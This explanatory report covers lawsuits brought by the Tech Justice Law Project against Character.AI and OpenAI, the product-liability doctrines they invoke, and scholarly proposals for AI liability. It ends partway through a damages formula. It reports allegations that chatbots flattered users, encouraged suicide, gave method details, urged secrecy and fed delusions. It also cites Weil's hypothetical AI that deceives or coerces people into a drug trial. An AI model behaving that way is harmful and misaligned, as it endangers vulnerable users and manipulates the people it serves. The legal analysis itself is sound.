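# The Tech Justice Law Project's Chatbot Lawsuits and the Debate over Tort Liability as AI Governance

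## The lawsuits and the law they rely on

The Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP), now called Tech Justice Law, is a US litigation and advocacy group that helps families and users sue the makers of AI chatbots. Most of its chatbot suits are against Character.AI, whose app lets people talk with invented characters, or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The plaintiffs allege that conversations with these products led to suicides, delusions and other injuries.

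The suits raise the broader question of whether courts can discipline AI developers by making them pay for harm. The argument that they can is mostly economic. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them whenever prevention costs less than paying. But that incentive weakens if injured people rarely win, or win only years after the company has replaced the product, because a developer can then treat the occasional payout as a cost of doing business.

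### Tort law in outline

Tort law lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them, usually for money. If a man carelessly cuts down a tree and it lands on his neighbor's car, the neighbor can sue him in tort, even though they had no contract and the man committed no crime. The neighbor generally has to show only that his claims are more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial.

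Most tort claims rest on negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. A shopkeeper who leaves spilled oil on the floor all afternoon is negligent toward the customer who slips on it. The two sides in such a case argue about the shopkeeper's conduct, such as what he knew and how easily he could have cleaned up the oil. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a plaintiff can sometimes shorten that argument by showing that the defendant broke a safety statute, as a driver does by running a red light.

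Under product liability law, manufacturers and sellers are responsible for harm caused by defects in their products, such as a kitchen fire started by a faulty toaster. A defect can be a manufacturing error in one unit, a flaw in the design that every unit shares, or a missing warning. The chatbot lawsuits allege design and warning defects. Plaintiffs often prove a design defect by showing that a safer design was feasible. If a ladder tipped over, for example, they might show that slightly wider feet would have kept it upright.

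Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm no matter how much care they took. In California, a dog's owner pays when the dog bites someone on the sidewalk, even if the dog had always been gentle and the owner held the leash. Product liability for defective designs is also called "strict", but it is weaker than the dog-bite rule because the plaintiff must still show that the design was defective. In practice, this raises many of the same questions about reasonable choices as a negligence case.

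Punitive damages are money a court awards beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter. A landlord who learns that a heater leaks gas, hides the inspector's report and keeps renting out the apartment could well have to pay them. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

Tort law responds to injuries that have already happened, and some writers consider this an advantage. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* is an August 2025 essay by Dean W. Ball, an AI policy writer who has often criticized American tort law. Ball contrasts tort law with regulation that tries to anticipate harm, and argues that regulators are poor at telling real risks from imagined ones. His example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. Sycophancy is central to the first suit against OpenAI, yet Ball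 found no mention of it in the European Union's AI Act, Colorado's AI statute or the main California bills. The example shows that lawmakers missed this harm, but not that courts will respond to it well. Relying on tort law also means that somebody has to be hurt before anyone can sue.

### TJLP and its partners

TJLP practices strategic litigation, which means choosing cases partly for their effect on the law and on an industry, as well as for what the client may recover. Its founding director is the lawyer Meetali Jain. TJLP's *Ensuring AI Safety* starts from the premise that conduct that would be illegal, exploitative or dangerous in a human being should not escape liability because software carried it out. TJLP therefore applies old doctrines, such as product liability and wrongful death, to new products. It rejects the industry's argument that AI products are constitutionally protected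 speech and therefore beyond regulation.

The group's usual partner is the Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC), a Seattle firm that Matthew Bergman founded in 2021 to sue technology companies over harm to vulnerable users. In a release by Tech Justice Law (2026), SMVLC says it wants companies to "elevate consumer safety to the forefront of" their economic analysis, an aim very close to the economic theory of tort. TJLP worked with the plaintiffs' firm Edelson PC on the first case against OpenAI and with the trial firm McKool Smith on two cases in October 2026.

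TJLP also lobbies for legislation and regulation, so it evidently does not regard lawsuits as a substitute for them. In October 2025 it endorsed the AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Durbin and Hawley that would create a federal right to bring product liability claims over AI. A year later the group urged the Food and Drug Administration to regulate health chatbots as medical devices.

### The cases from 2024 to 2026

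TJLP and SMVLC filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. TJLP calls it the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company. The plaintiff, Megan Garcia, is the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, Garcia alleges that a Character.AI chatbot held sexually explicit conversations with her son and appeared to normalize or even encourage his suicidal thoughts. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had invested heavily in the company. Google replied that the two companies are unrelated and that it never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models.

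In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the main claims proceed, including product liability and wrongful death, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In a ruling of this kind, which comes before any evidence, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. The ruling put pressure on the defendants but did not establish what happened to Sewell.

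*Raine v. OpenAI* followed on August 26, 2025, in San Francisco Superior Court. Matthew and Maria Raine allege that GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, encouraged and assisted the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam after months of conversation. Watwe (2025), in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, named Edelson and TJLP as the family's lawyers. TJLP investigated over the summer, building on its findings about Character.AI, and helped with all aspects of preparing and filing the original complaint. By mid-November it was no longer counsel, and Edelson now represents the Raines. OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

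On November 6, 2025, TJLP and SMVLC filed seven more suits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Relatives brought four of them after the deaths of Zane Shamblin (23), Amaurie Lacey (17), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joe Ceccanti (48). Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin brought the other three and say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. TJLP lists involuntary commitment, damaged professional reputations and debt among their injuries. The Lanier Law Firm joined TJLP and SMVLC in the Shamblin case.

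Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs mainly accuse OpenAI of knowingly releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. Fortune also listed assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter among the claims. Those are crimes, but these lawsuits are civil. The families cite the criminal statutes to support negligence per se, arguing that breaking a law against encouraging suicide would itself make OpenAI negligent.

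In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Settling lets the families end their cases without the risk of losing at trial, but it does little to clarify what the law requires of a chatbot maker. No jury decided whether Character.AI's product was defective or whether it caused a death. Other lawyers can still cite Conway's ruling, but it doesn't bind other courts because it is a federal trial judge's decision.

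TJLP continued to sue OpenAI in 2026. According to its announcement, it sued in May with SMVLC and a project at Yale Law School on behalf of parents who say their son died of an overdose after following ChatGPT's medical advice. On June 11, with SMVLC and the firm Susman Godfrey, it sued on behalf of the mother of a 24-year-old woman. Daily Journal's *OpenAI sued over chatbot's alleged role in young woman's suicide* (2026) reports her allegation that the chatbot reinforced her daughter's suicidal thoughts and discouraged her from seeking outside help. On July 1, TJLP and SMVLC sued on behalf of Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt.

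Sources differ on how many suits TJLP filed in October. Its October 16 release announces three. One, filed with SMVLC, concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose father says that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced the boy that life was suffering. In the other two, filed with McKool Smith, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count four suits by TJLP and its co-counsel, all dated October 14, and link to each complaint. Four is therefore the better figure, and the release omits *Gates v. OpenAI*. On October 26, TJLP separately announced a suit by a husband who says ChatGPT fueled his wife's delusions and her attempt to murder him. That is probably the Gates case, though the announcement's headline does not name him.

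On the same October day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, which Florida had already sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. This accusation is closer to consumer protection than to tort, and a state can bring such a case without representing any particular injured person. TJLP publicly supported the eight suits.

### The coordinated proceeding

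By the end of 2025, similar cases against OpenAI were pending before different judges across California. The state can put such cases before one judge through a coordinated proceeding. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate claim and may still get a separate trial. The plaintiffs share the expensive work before trial, especially collecting documents and testimony from the company.

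On November 14, 2025, the lawyers for the November plaintiffs petitioned to have their seven cases coordinated with *Raine*. In the petition, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they argued that all eight cases concerned the same model, GPT-4o, harm in or after April 2025, and the same design features: a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, prompts that kept conversations going, and round-the-clock availability. They estimated that preparing the eight cases for trial would require testimony from at least 20 corporate personnel, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Few families could pay for that alone. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which published the text, cautioned that a petition is advocacy, but the estimate is plausible.

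OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in a suit over a killing in Connecticut, opposed it. Judge Stephen M. Murphy heard the matter on January 30, 2026, and granted coordination in an order dated February 3. The proceeding is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP No. 5431. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported thirteen cases, but the signed order lists twelve. Murphy left out a thirteenth, *Knowlton*, because he had seen no evidence that its lawyers had given proper notice.

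Murphy also stayed all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge took over. During the stay, the parties could not file motions about the exchange of evidence or keep litigating whether the complaints were legally sufficient. The stay also delayed the Raines' case, which they had filed more than two months before the November plaintiffs sued.

In the Connecticut case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The state-court suit is about whether ChatGPT contributed to her death. Nearly all of TJLP's cases concern harm to users, but Adams's death is third-party harm, meaning injury to someone who neither made, sold nor used the AI system. Soelberg's estate, represented by a different law firm, has its own suit in federal court over his suicide. Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April Judge Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to put the federal case on hold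 in favor of the state one, doubting that the state proceedings would resolve everything in it. Coordination in California therefore does not combine all the litigation in one proceeding.

The proceeding has grown quickly. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported from a July 24 hearing that there were about two dozen suits and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The judge was only beginning to plan the litigation, which could last for years. On December 1, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated suits at 33. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published the same day, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. By then,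 the proceeding had produced no verdict, no reported ruling on whether the claims are legally sufficient, and no announced trial date. The Raines filed their suit more than fifteen months ago, whereas Garcia waited about seven months for a first ruling on her claims.

### What the plaintiffs ask for

The plaintiffs' first demand is compensation. In the death cases, the families bring both wrongful death and survival claims. A wrongful death claim covers the relatives' own loss, such as the loss of a child's companionship. In a survival claim, the estate pursues a claim that belonged to the person who died. The living plaintiffs seek compensation for their own injuries.

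The families also want punitive damages, which in a California death case ordinarily come only through the survival claim. The allegation about internal warnings matters most for these damages, because a jury is far more likely to punish a company that knew of a danger and released the product anyway than one that overlooked it, though either may owe compensation.

Finally, plaintiffs ask judges to order changes in how the companies behave. Garcia wanted Character.AI to stop training its models on children's data. The Raines went much further. In the complaint, which Hyperdimensional quotes on this point, they asked the court to make OpenAI:

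- verify the age of ChatGPT's users;
- require parental consent and provide parental controls for minors;
- end conversations automatically when self-harm or suicide methods come up;
- report to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts;
- build in refusals to questions about methods that users cannot get around;
- display prominent warnings about psychological dependency;
- stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without appropriate safety disclosures;
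- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

Ball seems right that these requests amount to public policy. Damages compensate for an injury and leave the company to work out how to prevent another. The Raines' list would decide much of this in advance, for hundreds of millions of people who have no part in the case, and the monitor would keep checking compliance long after the trial ended. Some items also involve trade-offs that a legislature would normally hold hearings about. Age checks take away some of adults' privacy, and ending a conversation may protect one person in distress but cut another off from the only conversation they were having. A judge hears about these trade-offs mainly from the two parties, neither of which represents users in general.

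The Raines seek these orders under California's Unfair Competition Law rather than tort law. Under that consumer protection statute, private plaintiffs can obtain court orders and the return of money, but not damages. The part of the suit that looks most like regulation therefore depends on a statute that the state legislature wrote and could amend. Even if a family won its negligence claim and a large award, the judge could still refuse every order on the list.

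TJLP has tried to prepare for when judges must choose among such orders. On May 14, 2026, it published *Designing Technology Remedies*, a report it presents as an evidence-based framework for holding the social media and generative AI chatbot industries accountable in court. The report appeared seven weeks after TJLP celebrated a jury verdict that found Instagram and YouTube liable for their design choices. Such a verdict establishes that a design was wrongful but does not determine what the company should build instead.

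## What the families must prove: product, defect and causation

To win on product liability, a family must show that the chatbot is a product, that its design or warnings were defective, and that the defect helped cause the death. The companies dispute all three points and also raise two defenses, the First Amendment and the federal statute Section 230, that could end a case before a jury hears it. Appeals courts have said little about any of these questions. The November plaintiffs' lawyers described a new field with "a paucity of appellate authority" in the petition that appears in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

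### Is a chatbot a product?

Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service affects how much a family must prove. If it is a product, the families can focus on its design and need not show that anyone at OpenAI was careless. If it is a service, like a tutoring session, they generally have to prove negligence, a standard that the law professor Gabriel Weil considers too lenient for AI developers. The Raines plead both strict product liability and negligence, so losing on product status would narrow their case but not end it.

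Courts developed product liability for physical objects, and it is awkward to apply to software. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, cites a 1984 California case in which the court looked for the "true object" of a transaction and concluded that a company supplying software on punch cards was selling a service. That case was a tax dispute, so it does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

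The best-known ruling on chatbots is Judge Conway's May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The legal guide that Florida's courts follow gave her little help, since its examples of products are things like a car, a water heater and a chair. She noted that courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. On that view, a novel that gives a reader a dangerous idea is not defective, although a copy with a toxic binding would be. Courts have split over apps. A Florida trial court had held that Lyft's app was a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver, because the plaintiff blamed the app for distracting the driver, not for any idea it expressed.

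Garcia objected to what the characters said, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide, and to the app's design. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked reporting mechanisms, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Conway held that Character.AI was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", as opposed to the ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning is generous to Garcia on some of the defects. An age check alone, for example, would have let a 14-year-old in, because the app was rated for ages 12 and up before August 2024.

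The case therefore did not establish that chatbots are products. Conway ruled only on the pleadings, before any evidence, and the parties settled before she could return to the question. The headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* omits her distinction between the app and its content. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) also overstated the ruling by describing the core issue as whether the language model itself is a defective product, which is broader than what Conway held about the app.

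Conway's distinction between design and content is also hard to apply. The internet law scholar Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls it illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is weak for age checks, which a company can add without changing what its characters say. It is much stronger for human mannerisms, which consist largely of words. Sycophancy, the main complaint about GPT-4o, is somewhere in between. The plaintiffs attribute it to OpenAI's design choices, but users encounter it only in what ChatGPT writes, so a California judge who adopted Conway's rule would have to decide whether it counts as design or content.

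Conway also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Garcia had alleged that the underlying model originated at Google and that its humanlike character made the app defective. Goldman fears that this reasoning could make any developer that supplies a model strictly liable for what other companies build with it, and that developers would then withhold their models from other companies. This liability falls on the company best placed to change the model, but that company may know little about how each customer uses it.

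### Speech and Section 230

Character.AI and Google argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the chatbot's output. According to Futurism, they applied this even to "speech allegedly resulting in suicide". Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer vendor had once asserted those of young male customers to challenge a drinking-age law. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She reasoned that speech expresses something, and that the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining how they were alike. She relied partly on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts to remove.

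Conway left open whether chatbot output is protected speech. Her critics think she should have decided the question in the companies' favor. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, says the ruling "misses the mark", and Goldman considers it obvious that words strung together are speech. The free-speech group FIRE argues in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. In a well-known 1988 case, a California appeal court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music.

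Chatbot output is probably speech in some sense, as the critics say, since people read it for its meaning. But the families allege that ChatGPT answered one distressed person for months about that person's own plans, whereas a record plays the same song to every listener. A court could call the output speech and still allow a claim over it.

OpenAI has also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act against the Raines, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. This 1996 law generally shields websites from liability for what other people post. If a restaurant review is defamatory, for example, the owner can sue the reviewer but usually not the review site. The article notes that how the law applies to AI remains uncertain.

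The uncertainty comes from the statute's wording. The statute protects a service from being treated as the publisher of information supplied by "another information content provider", and anyone even partly responsible for creating the information counts as a provider of it. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT recombines text other people wrote, in response to a prompt the user wrote. The families can reply that no other person wrote the sentences Adam Raine read. *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters*, a blog by the law firm Houston Harbaugh, frames the issue as whether a developer can be a neutral publisher of language that originates from a machine. The families seem to have the stronger argument, particularly where they object to a design choice such as ChatGPT's memory.

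The First Amendment defense also conflicts with the Section 230 defense, because insisting that ChatGPT's words are OpenAI's own expression makes it harder to argue that they are somebody else's content. Goldman suggests that Character.AI emphasized its users' right to listen partly to avoid saying who was speaking. Either defense, if courts accepted it broadly, would protect a developer from damages however careless it had been. Congress could respond to a Section 230 ruling against the families by amending the statute, but it could not override a First Amendment ruling that way.

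### What makes a design defective

California has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, which usually means comparing the design with a safer alternative. The Raines rely on both tests in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*.

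The Raines argue that no ordinary consumer would expect a chatbot to become a teenager's confidant and then encourage his suicide, or expect its safety features to weaken during normal use. To support the second point, they can quote OpenAI's August 2025 statement that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. They also cite OpenAI's published results for GPT-4o on a test about self-harm instructions, in which the model scored 100 percent on single questions but 73.5 percent in longer exchanges. OpenAI told the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release. That claim and the published results could both be true if the pre-release tests consisted mainly of single questions.

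California's Supreme Court, however, reserves the consumer-expectations test for products that ordinary people know well enough to judge how safe they should be. Jurors know that a car should not explode while stopped at a red light, but they may have no settled expectation of how a chatbot should behave after hundreds of hours of conversation with one person.

The risk-utility test is therefore likely to matter more. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that the American Law Institute, whose guidance judges often follow, adopted a version of the test for design defects in 1998, bringing this part of product liability closer to negligence. California law is more favorable to plaintiffs than that guidance, because once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This is a significant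 advantage against an AI company, which holds most of the relevant data.

One of the Raines' main allegations shows how the weighing would work. They say that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent, yet never ended a conversation. They propose automatic termination as the alternative and argue that it was feasible because ChatGPT already blocked requests for copyrighted text and forbidden images. But in one of their examples, ChatGPT refused to make an image and then offered to help with something else, which shows only that OpenAI could block a request, not that it could end a conversation. Their claim that ChatGPT once refused outright to discuss self-harm is better evidence, although they date the end of that rule to May 2024 in one passage and February 2025 in another.

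How much harm terminating conversations would prevent depends on where OpenAI set the threshold. In Adam's case, a 90 percent confidence threshold would have triggered termination up to 23 times, and a 50 percent threshold up to 181 times. Neither would have been triggered by the last image he uploaded, which the system scored at 0 percent despite his earlier messages. To catch it, OpenAI would have needed to assess the whole conversation, which the Raines say it could do. It is also uncertain whether a user who was cut off would turn to someone like his brother or open another chatbot.

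Termination can also harm other users. According to the petition in the Superior Court of California proceeding, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. A rule that wrongly cut off one in 10,000 of them each week would affect 70,000 people, including novelists and nurses with legitimate questions and suicidal people whom the conversation was helping. Altman acknowledged a milder drawback in October 2025, when he wrote that mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". A jury would probably give little weight to lost enjoyment when someone has died, but it should take much more seriously the possibility that ending a conversation could endanger somebody else.

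The families would have a stronger case for a narrower design, in which ChatGPT refuses to give any information about suicide methods but stays in the conversation and directs the user to human help. Novelists would lose a few details, but nobody would be cut off. This design is also closer to the advice the Raines cite from clinicians, who recommended that ChatGPT say it is not human and refer suicidal users to someone they trust or to the 988 crisis line.

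The test gives developers a reason to look for safeguards like this one before a court does. But the flagged messages are some of the Raines' best evidence, so a company might conclude that detecting less is legally safer. Courts can discourage this by treating the absence of monitoring as a possible defect in itself.

### Did the design cause the death?

In California, a defect must be a "substantial factor" in the harm. Its contribution must be more than trivial, but it need not be the main cause. The defendant generally isn't liable if the same harm would have happened without the defect.

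The Raines say that Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, was confiding in it by late fall, and was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March 2025. They allege that it set itself up as a rival to his family, supplied information about suicide methods and offered to draft a suicide note. They say that when he wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plans and stop him, it urged him to keep them secret. By their count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times. ChatGPT's total could include messages urging him to call a suicide hotline, which weakens the comparison.

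In its defence, OpenAI told the court that Adam had described recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law. It also cited the chatbot's 100-odd referrals to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The company attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "unauthorised", "unintended" and "unforeseeable" use of ChatGPT, and pointed out that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*).

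The misuse argument looks like the weakest of OpenAI's defenses. Manufacturers generally remain responsible for misuse they could foresee, and OpenAI had written instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to users who discuss suicide. Adam's own conduct could still reduce the damages. The referrals help OpenAI more, but they also suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected a crisis and continued the conversation, which is what the Raines object to. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show that he would otherwise have lived, but they don't excuse OpenAI if its product made them worse.

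General statistics can't settle whether a chatbot caused a particular death. The Raines quote Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people who die by suicide each week had probably discussed it with ChatGPT. With so many users, many such deaths would occur even if ChatGPT had no effect or prevented some. Suppose that 1,000 users of a chatbot would die by suicide in a year anyway, and that a bad design raises the number to 1,200. The design is then responsible for 200 deaths, but the chance that it caused any one of the 1,200 is one in six. With only this statistic, no family could show that the design more likely than not caused the death, and the company would pay for none of the 200. The families who are suing have better evidence in the chat logs, which record what the chatbot told a particular person and how that person responded.

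Even a family that proves this much must overcome the courts' traditional treatment of suicide as an intervening act, meaning a later, independent decision that relieves the defendant of liability. An employer who unfairly fires someone, for example, is usually not liable if that person later dies by suicide. Courts make exceptions for hospitals and jails, which have custody of the person, and for defendants who caused the mental state that led to the death. A 1960 California appeal decision allows liability for negligence that produces an uncontrollable impulse, but not where the person understood the act and could have resisted it. If the defendant intended to cause serious distress, the distress need only have been a substantial factor in the suicide. The families therefore have a reason to emphasize how months of conversation affected the user's mind, as well as what ChatGPT said on the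 last day.

California's Supreme Court has also limited who must try to prevent a suicide. In 1988 it held that church counselors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could argue that it owes chatbot users no more than a pastor owes the people he counsels. Conway's ruling suggests a distinction between creating a danger, as chatbot makers are accused of doing, and failing to rescue someone, as the church was accused of doing. She held that by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control, and so had a duty to take precautions. Garcia had conceded that Character.AI never had physical custody of her son, and Conway found that Garcia had cited no authority for treating control of the app as equivalent. Conway was deciding only whether a duty existed, however, and left causation to be proved later.

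Warning claims raise a separate causation problem, because a warning cannot prevent harm if nobody reads it. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of the danger, and Conway accepted this for the time being. Goldman asks whether a parent who did not use the app would have seen the warning.

### Opaque systems and the case for different rules

Even a model's developers often cannot explain why it produced a particular sentence. The law professor Mark Geistfeld writes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that this opacity has led many tort scholars to conclude that proving negligence or a defect will ordinarily be infeasible. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey disagree with that conclusion. Their February 2026 paper, *Untangling AI Liability*, argues that existing doctrines can handle most of the problem with little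 or no change.

Their main point is that negligence and design-defect law apply objective standards, which depend on the defendant's conduct and the product's performance, not on anyone's state of mind or how the AI reached its output. A jury can ask whether a reasonable company would have tested longer conversations before release, or whether a safer design was worth its cost, without knowing why GPT-4o wrote a particular reply.

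The Raines' evidence supports this view, since it consists largely of OpenAI's instructions to the model, its test scores and the chat logs. But opacity could still make causation hard to prove, because a family has to show that a different design would have led to a different conversation. Ramakrishnan (2026) objects more broadly that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, because society depends so heavily on the leading developers themselves to discover and reduce their models' risks. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check in advance that developers are investigating those risks properly.

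Abraham and Sharkey think the harder problem is whether to apply one rule to all AI or several. Tort law has moved over centuries toward uniform standards of care, but they argue that AI needs varied ones. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or statutory rules, depending on the use and the type of harm. They argue that treating all AI as a product, as a service, or as immune by analogy to Section 230 would usually be unworkable. Sharkey had supported product liability with fewer qualifications in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where she wrote that few approaches held as much promise. Campaigners still tend to favor a single rule. In *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, Tsalidis wants the most powerful AI systems to face the same product liability rules as cars and power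 tools.

Logue (2026) gives a good reason for varying the rule in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*. Under enterprise liability, a business pays for the injuries its activities cause even if it took every reasonable precaution. Logue would decide whether to apply it by looking at what risk remains after such precautions, who can reduce that risk and who can insure it. He rejects enterprise liability for AI financial advisers because a market crash hurts many customers at once, and neither the adviser nor an insurer can control or spread the losses.

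Varying the rule by use is harder with a general-purpose chatbot, because the same model can be a tutor, a source of medical information and a confidant, sometimes for the same person. The Raines say their son's relationship with the chatbot began with geometry homework. A court that followed Abraham and Sharkey would have to decide which rule governs that relationship.

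## Academic proposals for AI liability and how the suits compare

The families' lawyers want courts to apply existing law to injuries that chatbots have allegedly caused. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants tort law to make AI developers more careful about disasters that have not happened yet, including some so large that no court could collect the damages. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposed strict liability for advanced AI together with an unusual form of punitive damages.

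### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil's first premise is that AI developers profit from risks that fall on other people. A company and its customer both expect to benefit from the sale of an AI system, but the system may injure a third party. The price does not reflect the risk to third parties, which economists call a negative externality, so the company has too little reason to reduce it.

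Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that AI developers should pay for injuries after they occur, rather than pay a tax on risk in advance. A carbon tax works because officials can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, even though nobody can trace a flooded house to a particular car trip. With AI, Weil argues, it is hard to estimate beforehand how much risk a particular model adds, but it will often be possible to trace an injury to a particular system afterwards.

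He also thinks liability can work when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Strict safety rules impose costs immediately, so lawmakers have to agree that the danger justifies them. Under liability, a developer who is confident that its system is safe should expect to pay nothing. But a developer whose confidence is mistaken will release the system anyway and pay only after the harm has occurred.

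Weil's second premise is that negligence law is too narrow. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, compares AI development to driving an SUV. If the driver hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to ask similarly whether AI developers used well-established safety techniques. If no known technique would have prevented the injury, the developer would win, even though it could have chosen not to release the system.

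In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan disputes this. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision under which a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Instead, developers claim to have taken reasonable precautions, as OpenAI does in *Raine*. Ramakrishnan seems right about what negligence law allows, though it is too early to know how juries will use it. The dispute matters less to the chatbot suits, because the families mostly allege that OpenAI skipped precautions it already knew how to take. It would matter a great deal if a developer used every known precaution and still released a system it could not control.

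Weil would close this gap with strict liability. Courts already impose it on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and he would extend it to training and deploying some advanced AI systems. The developer would then have to weigh the whole risk, including when deciding whether to release the system at all. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he gives the example of a company that sees a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction and decides to wait six months for better safety tools. He admits that judges would find it strange to group software development with dynamite.

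Strict liability also has a weakness when the harm could bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion with the cautious release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, the company would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the cautious release. Under negligence, choosing the cautious release might persuade a jury that the company had taken reasonable care. Weil agrees that a bankrupt company cannot pay for a catastrophe, and he proposes making developers pay before one happens.

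### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would do this through near misses, cases in which an AI system causes a harm small enough to compensate but could easily have caused a catastrophe. His example is a system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The system has shown that it will harm people to reach its goal, and it was partly luck that the goal was only to fill a drug trial. The jury would then add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked.

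Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected the system to cause.
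- EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk.
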